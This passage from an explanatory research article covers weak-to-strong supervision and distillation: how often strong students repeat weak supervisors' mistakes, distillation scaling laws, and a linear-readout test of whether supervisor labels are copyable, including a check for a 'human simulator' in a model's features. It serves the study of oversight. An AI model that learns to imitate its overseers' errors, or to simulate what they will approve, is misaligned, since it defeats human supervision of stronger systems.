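| only the true-label model is right | 0% | 71.9% |
| only the supervisor is right | 100% | 42.2% |

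The students repeated only about 28% of the supervisor's mistakes on questions the true-label model got right, but they also failed to learn from many of the supervisor's correct answers. All of them were trained with a version of the confidence loss, which discourages copying, so these figures don't show how closely students would have imitated the supervisor under plain finetuning.

Similarity before training doesn't show whether a student can copy its supervisor. A student may disagree with its supervisor at first and still have features that let training reproduce every label. If similarity is high, the two models may share mistakes even before any imitation. In a comparison of 130 language models, the same researchers found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If supervisors and students follow this trend, more of the supervisor's mistakes will remain uncorrected as models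 become more capable, even when imitation is prevented.

### More labels from the same teacher

If a student fails to copy its supervisor only because data are limited, adding weak labels should eventually remove the gain. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. A teacher first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text. A student then trained from scratch to match the teacher's probabilities on other text, without using the actual next token as a label.

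In tests with 8 to 512 billion tokens of distillation data, some students that were larger than their teachers predicted real text better than those teachers, but only at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, the student's loss rose again until it matched its teacher's. In the linear model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, too many weak labels also remove the gain.

Busbridge and colleagues explain why the gain disappears, although Zeinalpour and Najafi describe the result as a finding without a mechanism. A larger student can represent its teacher's function, and once it has been trained on the teacher's outputs for enough kinds of text, it matches the teacher everywhere. This is the argument for realizable weak labels. Busbridge and colleagues say it doesn't explain why the student is better than its teacher at intermediate amounts of data.

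We would expect a copy to have the same loss as its teacher, but equal loss doesn't prove that the two models make the same predictions. A more direct test would be to measure the divergence between a large student and its small teacher on new text as the amount of data grows.

The scaling law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results is not further evidence of copying. It has the form

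student loss = teacher loss + a positive term that shrinks with student size and data.

They chose this form so that a sufficiently capable student would approach its teacher's loss. Because the added term is always positive, the formula can't represent a student that beats its teacher, even though some measured students did. The evidence that loss rises comes from the separate experiment on the amount of data.

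These students also differ from those of Burns and colleagues, which were trained on large amounts of text before they were trained on weak labels. A pretrained student may start out better than its supervisor, so its loss could change differently as it learns to copy.

*On Distillation in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that small, undertrained teachers can improve larger students if the training objective also includes predicting the actual next tokens in real text. Those tokens are true labels, so they would push even a student that could copy its teacher perfectly away from the teacher's errors.

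### Checking with a linear readout

A developer needs no true labels to test whether a supervisor's labels are close to realizable. The developer runs the strong model on unlabeled inputs, records its frozen features and collects the supervisor's outputs on the same inputs. The developer then fits a linear function from the features to the outputs by least squares. The average squared error on fresh inputs estimates ‖Q*w*‖², the part of the labels that no linear layer on these features can reproduce.

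For a two-class supervisor that outputs probabilities, the readout should predict log-odds, because a logistic student computes log-odds linearly. Fitting the readout to hard labels would be misleading, because a least-squares fit can leave a large misfit even when it predicts the supervisor's class on every input.

The measured error depends on the number of inputs. Suppose the features are Gaussian and the part that the readout can't express, the leftover, behaves like random noise. With *n* inputs and *d* features, the average error on fresh inputs is (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *d* − 1) times the true leftover, while the error on the fitted inputs is (*n* − *d*)/*n* times the true leftover. For 4,096 features and 8,193 inputs, the error is twice the true leftover on fresh inputs and half of it on fitted inputs. Getting the error on fresh inputs within 10% of the true leftover takes about 45,000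 inputs. Labeling that many is easy if the supervisor is a model but expensive if it is a person.

A student that trains only a linear layer, with plenty of labels and no penalty, will end up close to its supervisor if the leftover is small compared with the weak error. Suppose the supervisor's outputs have variance 1 and the readout explains 99% of it, leaving 0.01. By the triangle inequality from earlier, if the weak error is 0.25, the student error is between 0.16 and 0.36. If the weak error is only 0.01, the student error can be anywhere from 0 to 0.04. It is 0 when the unexplained 1% contains all of the supervisor's mistakes and the student removes them.

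If some true labels are available, the developer should therefore look separately at inputs that the supervisor gets wrong. A readout of the truth would match an accurate supervisor on most inputs but disagree with it on these. If a readout reproduces the supervisor's answers on these inputs, it has captured the supervisor's mistakes. With human supervisors, the developer could use this check to look for a human simulator in the features.

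A small leftover error shows that the student could copy its supervisor, but training may not produce a copy if there are too few labels, if training stops early, or if a weight penalty is used.

Full finetuning changes a model's features. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on weak labels, then fitted a linear layer to the resulting features using true labels. This layer was 78% accurate on average, compared with 72% for one fitted to the original features. Finetuning had made the true answers easier to read out linearly, and it may do the same for a supervisor's mistakes. Testing whether a linear layer can reproduce the supervisor's outputs from the original features is therefore not enough to determine what a finetuned student will learn. Repeating the test after finetuning would show whether those outputs had become easier to read out.

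A nonlinear last layer can copy anything that a linear one can, if it can compute linear functions. It may also copy a supervisor that a linear layer fits poorly, such as one whose mistakes depend on a combination of two features. A check of whether a student can copy its supervisor should therefore use the same kind of last layer as the student.

Charikar and colleagues measured misfit, the disagreement between a student and its supervisor, on fresh inputs. Their students were linear layers trained on frozen features, and their largest strong model had 335 million parameters. Mulgund and Pabbaraju made similar measurements for classifiers in 2025, using GPT-2 models. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading systems, and their results may not hold for those systems, because more pretraining may give a model features that predict its supervisor better.
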